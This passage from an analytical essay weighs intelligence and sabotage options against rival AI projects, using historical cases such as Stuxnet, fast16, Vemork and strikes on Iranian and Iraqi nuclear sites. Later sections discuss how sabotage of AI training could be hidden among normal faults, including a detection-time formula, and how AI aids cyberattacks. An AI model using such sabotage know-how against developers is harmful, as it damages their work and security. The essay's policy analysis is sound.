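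Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by requiring digital watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to avoid losing government contracts or access to markets. The cartel could make some weapons easier to monitor, but a developer could try to hide a military system by leaving out the watermark. The rules also wouldn't reveal whether a civilian project was close to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if cheating brought no more than a small, short-lived advantage and the first state to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. Those conditions would not hold in the situation where Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to attack.

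Inspectors may not need to see a site's secrets to verify what it is doing. With confidential computing, both sides would approve a program in advance and submit encrypted data to it. The hardware would run the program without showing either side the other's data, and would output only a short result, such as pass or fail. Baker and colleagues propose similar "trusted clusters", in which the inspecting state would supply and secure the computers and the inspected state would control what information left the room. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

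This is a good answer to the fear of losing trade secrets, provided the hardware is secure, and it weakens the claim that inspectors must see a company's algorithms and data. It works best for rules that a program can test, such as a limit on training compute, and less well for judging how close a project is to a dangerous result. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, and METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest the same.

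Confidential computing does less to reduce the fear of attack. Baker and colleagues accept that a rival could use a declaration of data centres as a target list, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because each also had nuclear forces, such as submarines, that didn't depend on keeping those bases secret. A state that expected sabotage of its AI projects would have more to lose by declaring its sites, especially smaller ones that rivals hadn't found. Inspectors would also learn how the power and cooling were laid out. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could instead report only their approximate location, but this would probably require more secure chips than those now in use.

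## The record of intelligence on secret programmes

Without inspections, a state must rely on its intelligence services to find and understand a foreign AI project. Most of what those services know about AI is secret. But they have tracked foreign weapons programmes since the 1940s, and historians can now compare much of what the services reported with what turned out to be true.

### Programmes that stayed hidden

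American analysts knew in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but not how far it had got. The official *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Americans found out because a weather aircraft on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, according to the National Security Archive. The CIA's director argued that his agency was only "a few months" out, which is true of the earliest possible date, but the most probable date was almost four years too late.

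The debris didn't immediately change every analyst's view. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in a paper more than two weeks after the flight, and three days before President Truman announced the test. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their office had cut itself off from nearly all the defence and foreign policy establishment.

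Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that neither Western intelligence services nor the IAEA knew of Saddam Hussein's massive secret nuclear weapons project until they found it by chance at the end of the 1991 Gulf War. By then, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars on it over nearly a decade.

Many observers then made the opposite mistake and concluded that Saddam had been within months of a bomb. The IAEA reported in 1997 that Iraq could have made one from its own material in 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date was too early, because the project had enriched only tiny quantities of uranium, none of it to a high level. He blames the poor progress on political interference and unreliable foreign suppliers. Western intelligence services had therefore missed the project and, once they knew about it, failed to see how badly it was going.

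The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted longer and was much bigger. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, the Soviet Union ran five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them under a supposedly civilian drug company called Biopreparat. Western governments had suspicions, and The Spectator (1993) recalls that the CIA blamed weapons research for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Kremlin denied this, but Russia's president later admitted it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says the full scale of the programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Even the defectors had gaps in their knowledge, because Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know high-level decisions about how the military would use the weapons.

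Argentina kept a uranium enrichment plant secret from 1978 until its president announced it in 1983. About a dozen people knew of the entire project. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, the political scientist Alexander Bollfrass compares American, British and West German reports on Argentina and India. He finds no mention of the plant in any of those written before the announcement, although the CIA later claimed to have known about it since 1981. A former Argentine official's account may explain this. The official said that an American attaché saw something in satellite images and asked to visit, but the Argentines camouflaged everything and the attaché left without talking to anyone.

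India hid much less, and analysts still failed to predict its first nuclear explosion. In 1969, British intelligence promised six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground one, though it added that India could probably conceal a simple demonstration for some time. In 1972, American analysts put the odds of a test in the next several years at roughly even, but then turned their attention elsewhere. Neither country's analysts had warned their leaders before India exploded a device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Analysts knew about both the reactor and the plutonium, but had assumed India wouldn't break the conditions of the deal.

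### A plant found during construction

In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant, now known as Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Until then, Iran had declared only one enrichment site. Bowen, Dover and Goodman explain in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* that Iran had realised foreign services knew about the plant and had sent the IAEA a short, vague letter admitting that a second site existed. IAEA inspectors then began to monitor the plant. The letter and the inspections confirmed what the three governments' intelligence services already believed.

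Fordow is good evidence that intelligence services can find a buried site before it is finished, but it was one site in a country that several services had watched closely for years. Those services also disagreed about what Iran wanted. In December 2007, American agencies publicly concluded that Iran had halted its military nuclear work in 2003, while some European allies reportedly thought the work had probably continued.

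Bowen and colleagues also count Libya as a success. American and British agencies had insight into the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in October 2003 a ship carrying his centrifuge parts to Libya was stopped. Libya gave up its weapons programmes two months later. But American analysts had overestimated some of Libya's capabilities, and Israel had missed Libya's purchases altogether. That failure reportedly led Israel to review all its intelligence on the region, which is how it discovered a reactor in Syria.

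### Alarms that proved false

In 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. British agencies reached similar conclusions. Both were wrong, but it took the invasion and occupation of Iraq in 2003 to establish this. American search teams, with unrestricted access to the country, found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

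The miss of 1991 helped cause this false alarm. Hymans argues that officials in Washington spent the 1990s suspecting that Iraq was again hiding something big, and that the fear of finding out too late was a key reason for the war. Iraq had also misled inspectors before, and Bollfrass thinks its deliberate vagueness about its weapons, meant to deter Iran, probably influenced American estimates. A government might be similarly vague about its AI progress if it thought rivals would be more careful around a country that seemed close to a breakthrough.

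The other false alarm led to a smaller attack on much thinner evidence. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan's capital, Khartoum. Officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to VX, a nerve agent. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that they said contained a chemical used to make VX. The factory made medicines, and no independent investigation has confirmed that it made anything else. The American government froze the owner's assets and released them in 1999 after he sued. It never withdrew its claim, which was harder to check because the strike had destroyed the factory.

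Analysts may have good reasons to err towards overestimating a threat. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* says that analysts of the Soviet Union tended to hedge towards the most plausible worst case, because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would merely lead to "over insurance". In August 1950, only a year after the surprise of the first Soviet test, a memo credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs when it had no stockpile ready for use. This habit is fairly sensible when the estimate decides how many aircraft to buy, but dangerous when it decides whether to bomb someone, because an overestimate can then lead to an unnecessary attack.

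### Whether services overestimate or underestimate

A few famous cases can't show whether intelligence agencies overestimate secret programmes more often than they underestimate them. For *Misestimation*, a 2014 article that grew out of the 2006 conference paper *Misunderestimation*, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied 16 of the 25 states that researchers think tried to develop nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. They compared American estimates of each programme's progress with what was later learned about it. They found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, and that policy was the main cause among the four types they examined, which also included culture, organisations and institutions.

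Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion after searching government archives for Cold War estimates by American, British and German intelligence services. He describes his results in a 2018 article for Good Authority. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) provides a third count, covering close to 200 American assessments of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons.

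| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and Mount | 16 states that sought nuclear weapons | Nine overestimated |
| Bollfrass | American and British estimates during the Cold War | Well over 90% correct; underestimates ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s |
| Miller | American assessments of intentions, 1957 to 1966 | Close to 80% of testable ones correct |

The figure of nine comes from Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 profile of Montgomery, and does not cover all 25 states. If the service had overestimated none of the nine states left out, the share it overestimated would fall from 56% to 36%. If it had overestimated all of them, the share would rise to 72%.

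Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery and Mount counted one verdict per country, however many estimates analysts wrote about it, and included only countries that probably wanted a bomb. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, many of which could have been easy to get right. For example, a service that reported once a year for ten years on 20 countries, two of which had secret weapons programmes, could report every time that nothing was going on. It would be right in 180 of 200 reports, or 90% of the time, and miss both programmes. The services Bollfrass studied did much better than that, since they detected a lot of real activity. But a high percentage of correct reports doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be right, which is what a government considering an attack most needs to know.

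The verdicts can also change. Montgomery told Koch that American warnings about a uranium enrichment programme in North Korea looked dubious and had grown more ominous as Washington's policy hardened. A few months later, in November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a new plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. That makes North Korea a poor example of exaggeration, although the plant may have been built well after the first warnings and so doesn't prove that they were accurate at the time. The CIA missed Israel's nuclear facility at Dimona, and other countries' services did worse. But the case is hard to score because Israel has never admitted to making weapons there, so, as the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* notes, only the outlines of the programme's history are known.

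Miller's most encouraging result is that American assessments went from very inaccurate in the late 1950s to very accurate in the 1960s. Under an alternative coding in the study's online appendix, they were right 48.9% of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 82.7% of the time from 1960 to 1966. Miller credits the improvement to lessons from early failures. Analysts can learn this way only if they find out within a few years whether they were right, which happens when a country either tests a bomb or doesn't.

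All these counts leave out programmes that were never discovered and successes that are still secret. Fordow might be one of those secret successes today if Iran hadn't realised that foreign services had found it. Bollfrass adds that inquiries and journalists expose failures more often than routine competence. The known cases are therefore biased in both directions, and no one can calculate the size of the bias because no one can count the missing cases.

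### What outsiders know about Chinese AI

No archive yet shows what intelligence services reported about foreign AI, so outsiders have to judge from public reactions and published estimates. The best-known surprise came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the leading American ones at reasoning tasks. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Investors clearly had not expected it, but it is much less clear whether intelligence agencies had. They would not have needed spies to anticipate it, because DeepSeek had published a detailed paper a month earlier on the model from which it built R1.

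The same episode shows how hard it was to establish how many chips the company had. DeepSeek reported in its paper that it had trained the earlier model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* two months later, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Both numbers could be right, since a company can own far more chips than it uses for one training run. But the second is about 24 times the first, and an analyst who took the smaller number for DeepSeek's whole stock could badly underestimate what it could do next.

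Estimates of the total number of AI chips in China are also imprecise. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range runs from enough chips for one cluster barely large enough for outsiders to detect to enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips. If a tenth of the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to smaller companies and unknown owners were in China, their total for the country would be 30% higher.

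Official statements add little. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The Chinese government had announced a very similar goal in 2017. A public document would leave out the agencies' best information, so this is weak evidence that they know little. Jacob Stokes advises the agencies to start assessing what intelligence could justify an attack, which suggests he thinks this work is at an early stage.

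### How far the comparison holds

Large AI sites are much more visible than most weapons plants, which is a reason for optimism. Companies advertise their models and recruit openly, and many publish their methods. Iraq's project and Argentina's plant had no such publicity. An intelligence service that wanted to know which Chinese companies were training large models in 2026 could learn a good deal from the companies' own announcements.

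Visibility helps less than one might expect. Bollfrass found that analysts were less accurate about larger and more complex nuclear programmes, and that collecting more information didn't seem to make up for the difficulty. They were also less accurate when a programme produced nuclear energy. AI projects are large and complex too, and most of their output is commercial. Bollfrass also found that programmes that relied heavily on imports were harder to assess, even though foreign supply chains should be easier to follow. American and British services watched Khan import equipment and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Tracking chip purchases may therefore be a poor way to judge Chinese AI.

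Hymans's account of Iraq suggests another problem with counting purchases, because Iraq spent its billion dollars and got almost no usable material. Of the ten dedicated nuclear weapons projects that began after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years on average. An intelligence service that judged the projects by their ambitions and budgets would have overestimated most of them. With AI, a service could just as easily make the opposite error. DeepSeek's engineers got more out of limited compute than many people in the United States thought possible, and a service that inferred capabilities from chip counts alone would have underestimated them.

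Nuclear analysts also have firm physical facts to work with. A bomb needs a known minimum of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a state with none can't have one, and a test scatters debris that an aircraft can collect. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI system would need, and the amount may fall as methods improve. The closest thing to a test is the release of a model, which the developer controls. A developer that kept its best system for internal research would leave no similar evidence for analysts to collect.

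The nuclear record is weakest on intentions, which matter even more with AI. Bowen and colleagues distinguish a state's desire to have a weapon from a "latent intention", in which it gathers the equipment and knowledge without deciding to use them. Every country with a large AI industry could be said to have such a latent intention. Bollfrass found that analysts usually described current nuclear capabilities accurately, but that more raw information about intentions didn't reliably help them understand those intentions. In 2005, a commission that investigated the mistakes over Iraq said the United States knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many dangerous adversaries "and even less about the intentions" behind them, as quoted in an article published by the CIA.

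Iraq's project stayed hidden for nearly a decade, Argentina's plant for about five years, and the full scale of Biopreparat for more than fifteen. A service with a 20% chance each year of uncovering a secret programme would have an 89% chance of doing so within ten years, which is good odds against a slow nuclear effort. Its chance would be 36% within the two years that a large data centre takes to build, and about 5% within a three-month training run. A service that was already watching the right company would do better, but there is no historical example of one that had to find a programme, understand it and convince its government in a few weeks.

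Inspections may improve intelligence on secret programmes. Bollfrass found that nuclear intelligence tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, because the inspectors' presence made secret work harder to hide, even though they only checked the accounts of declared sites. Analysts also learned from states' refusals to make commitments. They could infer from India's rejection of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, but not when it would use that option. There is no comparable treaty on AI for states to reject, and no inspectors visit their data centres.

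## What covert sabotage has achieved

If an intelligence service finds a dangerous project in time, the next step after espionage on the MAIM ladder is covert sabotage, which is meant to stop the project without starting a war. States have tried this against nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and enough is now public to compare their aims with the results.

### Heavy water in Norway

Germany's wartime physicists wanted heavy water for a reactor, to slow neutrons so that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Their only large source was the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, and the Allies set out to cut off the supply. The Allies had unusually good access, because the plant's former chief engineer had escaped to Britain and Norwegian agents lived near the site. Their first attempt still failed in November 1942, when two gliders carrying British troops crashed, and the Germans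 executed the survivors.

In February 1943, nine Norwegian saboteurs got into the plant at night, blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, destroying about 500 kilograms of it, and escaped. The Germans knew at once that this was sabotage. They had the plant running again in about two months and guarded it so heavily that the Allies gave up on another such raid. After American bombers attacked in November, Germany decided to move its remaining stock. In February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying it across a lake, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian.

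Cutting off the supply of Norwegian heavy water therefore took four operations over fifteen months, including an overt bombing raid. Kurt Diebner, one of the German physicists, later blamed the loss of the heavy water for their failure to get a reactor working. But the German army had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies probably delayed a reactor, but Germany had no bomb project close enough to success for them to stop.

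### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware that the United States and Israel developed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. The best-informed account of its preparation is *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, from the cybersecurity news site Zero Day. It reports that the attackers wanted to do gradual damage that Iranian engineers couldn't explain, and so gain time to get Iran back into negotiations.

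The Stuxnet attackers needed a lot of preparation and an insider. They began registering internet domains for the operation in November 2005, tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006, and had a Dutch agent install the malware in Iran in autumn 2007. They also had to know which control equipment the plant used, which even the IAEA's inspectors didn't know.

An early version of Stuxnet interfered with valves in a third of the cascades (groups of 164 connected centrifuges) in one part of the Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed and hid the change from the operators.

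Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway, by some accounts at a rate of 10% a year. At that rate, Iran would have expected to lose about 220 in three months, so losing 1,000 in such a period would be between four and five times normal. The losses were concentrated in one section of 18 cascades:

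| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, without uranium | Out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

This section of the plant was clearly in trouble, and it hadn't recovered by August 2010. The number of cascades enriching uranium had already halved by November 2009, before Iran disconnected any. Albright and his co-authors called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they also considered whether a batch of parts had been badly made. They couldn't confirm that the plant had the type of equipment Stuxnet attacked.

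Analysts disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The security company Kaspersky thought it might have set Iran back five years or more. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and argues that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran. The enrichment plant's performance improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet was thought to be damaging it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka's argument that the attack made Iran protect its facilities better, while the rest of the world relaxed because it believed the programme had suffered a major setback. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's intermediate view that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate".

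Part of this disagreement is about what to compare production with. Albright and colleagues also found that uranium production rose in the winter when the centrifuges broke, but that it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. In a February 2011 update, quoted by Dawn, they concluded that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. Barzashka concedes that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet. So production could have risen steadily and still fallen short of Iran's plans, and nobody outside Iran knows what those plans were.

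The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This increase doesn't show whether sabotage slowed the growth, because the stock keeps growing as long as any centrifuges are working.

A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss was small. If every installed centrifuge had been enriching uranium, losing 1,000 of the 8,692 for six months would have reduced output by about three weeks of production. The time engineers spent looking for the cause and any decision to expand more slowly would add to that. These indirect losses could easily be larger than the direct one, but it is very hard to see how the total delay could reach five years.

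Stuxnet went undetected for about three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. Iran then shut down many centrifuges, which probably limited further damage. Zero Day argues that the discovery also left Iranian engineers unable to trust their equipment, so they had to consider sabotage whenever something failed. This is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) compared Stuxnet's costs and benefits for the attackers and the defenders. According to a Belfer Center brief based on that article, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was "relatively ineffective". Slayton doesn't judge the operation by cost alone, since an expensive operation can still be worthwhile if its result is valuable enough. A government that believed its survival was at stake would gladly spend more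 than its rival, but it would care much more if the operation gained it only a few weeks or months.

### Killings and explosions in Iran

Lindsay has since come to see Stuxnet differently. The announcement of a talk he gave for the Hertie School in Berlin describes it as part of covert campaigns that lasted two decades. This is a fair criticism of judging sabotage by a single operation, as the calculation above does. The rest of the campaign against Iran was more violent, and most observers attribute it to Israel.

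Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers with links to the nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb and later headed the country's atomic energy organisation. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's nuclear weapons project. The attackers presumably wanted to remove expertise and frighten other scientists. They didn't have to enter any nuclear site, but they had to know who mattered to the programme and where they would be.

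The time Iran lost to the killings of its scientists is impossible to measure. Enrichment kept growing after the first killings, but they may have hurt weapons research, which outsiders could see much less of. The deaths were public, and although whoever ordered them stayed hidden, Iran immediately blamed Israel. It gave scientists bodyguards and hanged a man it had convicted of the first murder. Israel blamed Iran for bombs aimed at Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia in February 2012. After Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and restricted inspections.

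The explosion at Natanz in July 2020 had a narrower target, a building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Israeli television later reported that the attackers had hidden explosives in material supplied for the site. The blast wrecked much of the building. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that Iran might need up to two years to recover, much longer than any careful estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet. Iran soon acknowledged the sabotage and announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain.

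In April 2021, a blackout stopped Iran's main enrichment plant. In The Intercept (2021), Albright argued that the attackers wanted to destroy centrifuges, which can shake themselves apart if they lose power suddenly, though some reports assumed that the target was the power supply. Broken centrifuges have to be replaced, which is harder than restoring electricity. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* adds that the uranium gas inside them would have solidified. The attackers also had to disable the backup supply, which suggests they knew the plant well. Iran named a suspect who it said had already left the country. American and Israeli officials initially estimated that repairs would take at least nine months.

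Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, which is technically a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Iran was negotiating with Western governments at the time and had other reasons to put pressure on them, so the sabotage may have been only the occasion for a step it would have taken anyway. Still, Iran responded to two of these attacks by moving closer to a bomb and to a third by moving equipment underground, and a count of the months of production lost leaves out both effects.

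AI developers could respond in similar ways. A government could take over a company's project, order the company to work faster, or move its chips to a better-protected site. Killing researchers would be the murder of civilians. It would also do less damage to a company that employs hundreds of researchers and has much of their work on file than to a small secret programme.

### Fast16 and false calculations

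All of these operations damaged equipment or killed people. An older piece of malware, made public only in 2026, targeted calculations instead. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported on an analysis by the security company SentinelOne of fast16, a program dating from 2005. It tampered with high-precision calculation software and spread to other computers at the same site so that they would all produce the same wrong results.

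SentinelOne could only guess at the purpose of fast16. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed that the malware targeted two commercial engineering programs. The malware became active only when these programs simulated a powerful explosion compressing a material to a density that uranium reaches inside a nuclear weapon. Symantec concluded that the attackers were almost certainly sabotaging nuclear weapons research. Because two companies have examined the code, the claim that fast16 falsified scientific calculations looks solid.

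Much less is known about whether the sabotage worked. Zero Day reports that experts are certain the target was Iran, but quotes Albright as saying he can't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. If American intelligence agencies were right that Iran stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date of the code, there may have been few simulations left to sabotage. Albright thinks that research continued on a small scale, mostly on computers. That would have made the simulations an especially good target, because the engineers had no physical tests to compare them with.

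The attackers needed detailed knowledge of weapons physics and probably a continuing source inside the programme. Fast16 could interfere with up to ten versions of the software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests they did so because the engineers had noticed strange results, blamed the software and gone back to the older version.

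Albright thinks the false results would have made good designs appear to fail, wasting the engineers' time and damaging morale. But Symantec says that the users' reaction is unclear, that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, and that the malware might instead have made bad designs appear to work. It expects that either error would have delayed a weapon, but nobody has evidence of how long any delay lasted. It is also unclear whether the victims ever found the malware. Its name appeared in a leak of American intelligence tools in 2017, twelve years after it was written.

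Fast16 is the closest known precedent for corrupting an AI project's computations. It shows that a capable attacker could build such a tool two decades ago, but not that the tool delayed anyone.

### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations often disappoint because the attacker has to exploit weaknesses in someone else's system without being noticed. This limits the operation's speed, its intensity (how much damage it does) and the attacker's control over its effects. Improving one tends to make the others worse. A quick operation leaves less time to study the target, so it is likely to do less damage or have unintended effects. A more damaging operation is more likely to be discovered, and the victim can then remove the attacker's access.

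Maschmeyer developed the argument from Russian operations against Ukraine. In 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but the power was back within hours. In 2017, the NotPetya malware did far more damage and spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

Stuxnet fits this pattern quite well. It was installed in Iran at least two years after the first known preparations, and the heaviest known losses came about four years after those preparations. The attackers limited the damage but still lost control of where the malware spread. Fast16 fits less neatly, because its developers built it to stay inside the target's network and there is no sign that it got out. But they may have achieved that control by accepting a slow operation with an uncertain effect.

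The trilemma describes a tendency, and an attacker can avoid part of it by preparing early. A state that already has access to a developer's systems when a dangerous training run begins doesn't need two years to get in. But it would have to choose its target long before it knew which project mattered, and keep its access secret while the developer changed its code, chips and perhaps data centres. Fast16's creators apparently managed this with commercial software that was updated occasionally, but AI developers rewrite their training software far more often.

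### Access to an AI developer

In some respects, AI developers are easier targets than Natanz was. Their staff need good connections to one another and to the outside world, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most companies poor. A saboteur targeting a cluster of Nvidia chips can also buy or rent the same chips to rehearse on, whereas Stuxnet's developers had to rehearse on centrifuges of a kind that few people outside Iran and Pakistan had seen.

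Slayton's article gives another reason to expect AI projects to be more exposed to sabotage. She finds that attackers have less of an advantage against physical infrastructure than against information networks. Her unfavourable verdict on Stuxnet comes from comparing costs in an attack on machinery, so it shouldn't be applied without adjustment to attacks that corrupt data or code, which stay inside the network.

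States can also sabotage a programme through its supply chain. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey, although the damage was limited. They also thought that years of disrupting Iran's illegal purchases had significantly slowed its centrifuge programme. A Chinese developer that relies on smuggled chips might be similarly vulnerable, since it can't easily return a suspicious delivery or ask the manufacturer to check it.

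Insiders have the best access. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers, fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models in a research project. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company said that press reports of much larger losses were exaggerated and that its commercial products were unaffected. There is no evidence that any government was involved, but the case suggests that a state could disrupt training at a large developer if it recruited the right person.

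### Telling sabotage from an ordinary fault

Large training runs break down all the time. Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 come to about 7.8 a day, and nobody suspects sabotage. An attacker could try to hide a few more among them. Suppose interruptions happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a day, and sabotage raises that rate by a fraction $x$. Over $T$ days it adds $\lambda x T$ interruptions, while the normal number typically varies by about $\sqrt{\lambda T}$. If the developer becomes suspicious when the excess reaches three times this variation, then it needs

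$$T = \frac{9}{\lambda x^2}$$

days to notice. At Meta's rate, a 10% increase would take about 115 days to stand out, by which time many training runs would be over. But in 54 days it would add only about 42 interruptions, which a developer that already deals with 419 could probably tolerate. If the attacker doubled the number of interruptions, the increase would be noticeable in little more than a day.

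Here the trade-off between secrecy and damage favours the developer. But engineers who notice an increase may not know its cause. They would first suspect a bad batch of parts or a recent software change, as fast16's targets apparently did, and might reasonably spend weeks checking those explanations.

Corrupted results would be harder to notice than interruptions because the run would appear to go well. An attacker could make a promising method look useless, and the researchers might drop it without suspecting sabotage, since disappointing results are normal in AI research. This kind of sabotage would target experiments, which account for most research spending, rather than final training runs.

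A developer also has defences that Iran's weapons designers lacked. It can test the finished model directly, whereas they relied on simulations of a weapon they dared not build. It can repeat an important experiment on another company's chips, using a clean copy of the software. Fast16 infected the whole network, so repeating a calculation on another computer there would not have exposed the sabotage. But Anthropic, for example, uses sites that belong to three different owners, so an attacker would have to corrupt several of them in the same way, or corrupt the code before it reached any of them.

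Such checks use compute and researchers' time, so even a false suspicion of sabotage would slow a project a little. That delay might be the most reliable effect an attacker could hope for. The suspicion would also give the developer a reason to improve its security, as Stuxnet did for Iran.

### AI on both sides of an attack

AI could change these conclusions, which mostly rest on operations from before 2022. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models were quickly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. If this continues, attackers could search a target's software for weaknesses and adapt their tools to new versions much faster. That would loosen the limit on speed that Maschmeyer describes, and matter most against a training run that lasts only weeks.

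The institute's tests cover only part of what sabotage requires. Breaking into a simulated network doesn't show that a model could identify which of a developer's hundreds of experiments is important, or falsify the results subtly enough that the developer's researchers believe them. Stuxnet also depended on a person who could get into Natanz. Better hacking would do little to remove the need for such a person at a site with no outside network connection, although few AI developers currently isolate their sites in this way.

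Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses first. Fast16 is a small example. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the code in 2019 and failed for years to work out what it did. According to Zero Day, he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk succeeded after they used AI. If a developer with similar tools thought to look for sabotage, it might recognise within days an attack that would once have gone unexplained.

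*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character* (2025) reviews the arguments and leaves open whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. It finds that scholars lean towards thinking attackers have the advantage today, though there is no consensus. This general balance doesn't account for the fact that a leading AI project probably has the best AI. A state that fell behind and wanted to sabotage the leader would have to get past defences that the leader's own models had helped to build, and this would become harder the further behind it fell. If the leader decided to sabotage a rival that was catching up, its better AI would give it an advantage.

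## Open strikes on nuclear programmes

A state that attacks openly can do far more damage than a saboteur, and can do it in minutes, but it also has to face the response. Israel and the United States have openly bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, and Israel bombed one in Syria. Other governments planned similar attacks but called them off, including two against China.

### Osirak

Israel could find Iraq's Osirak reactor without spies because France had sold it openly, French engineers were building it near Baghdad, and it was under IAEA safeguards. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Israel suggested joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites to Iran in 1977, but Iran wasn't interested. After Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iranian jets attacked Osirak but caused only minor damage. Israel destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started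 operating, in a raid that killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

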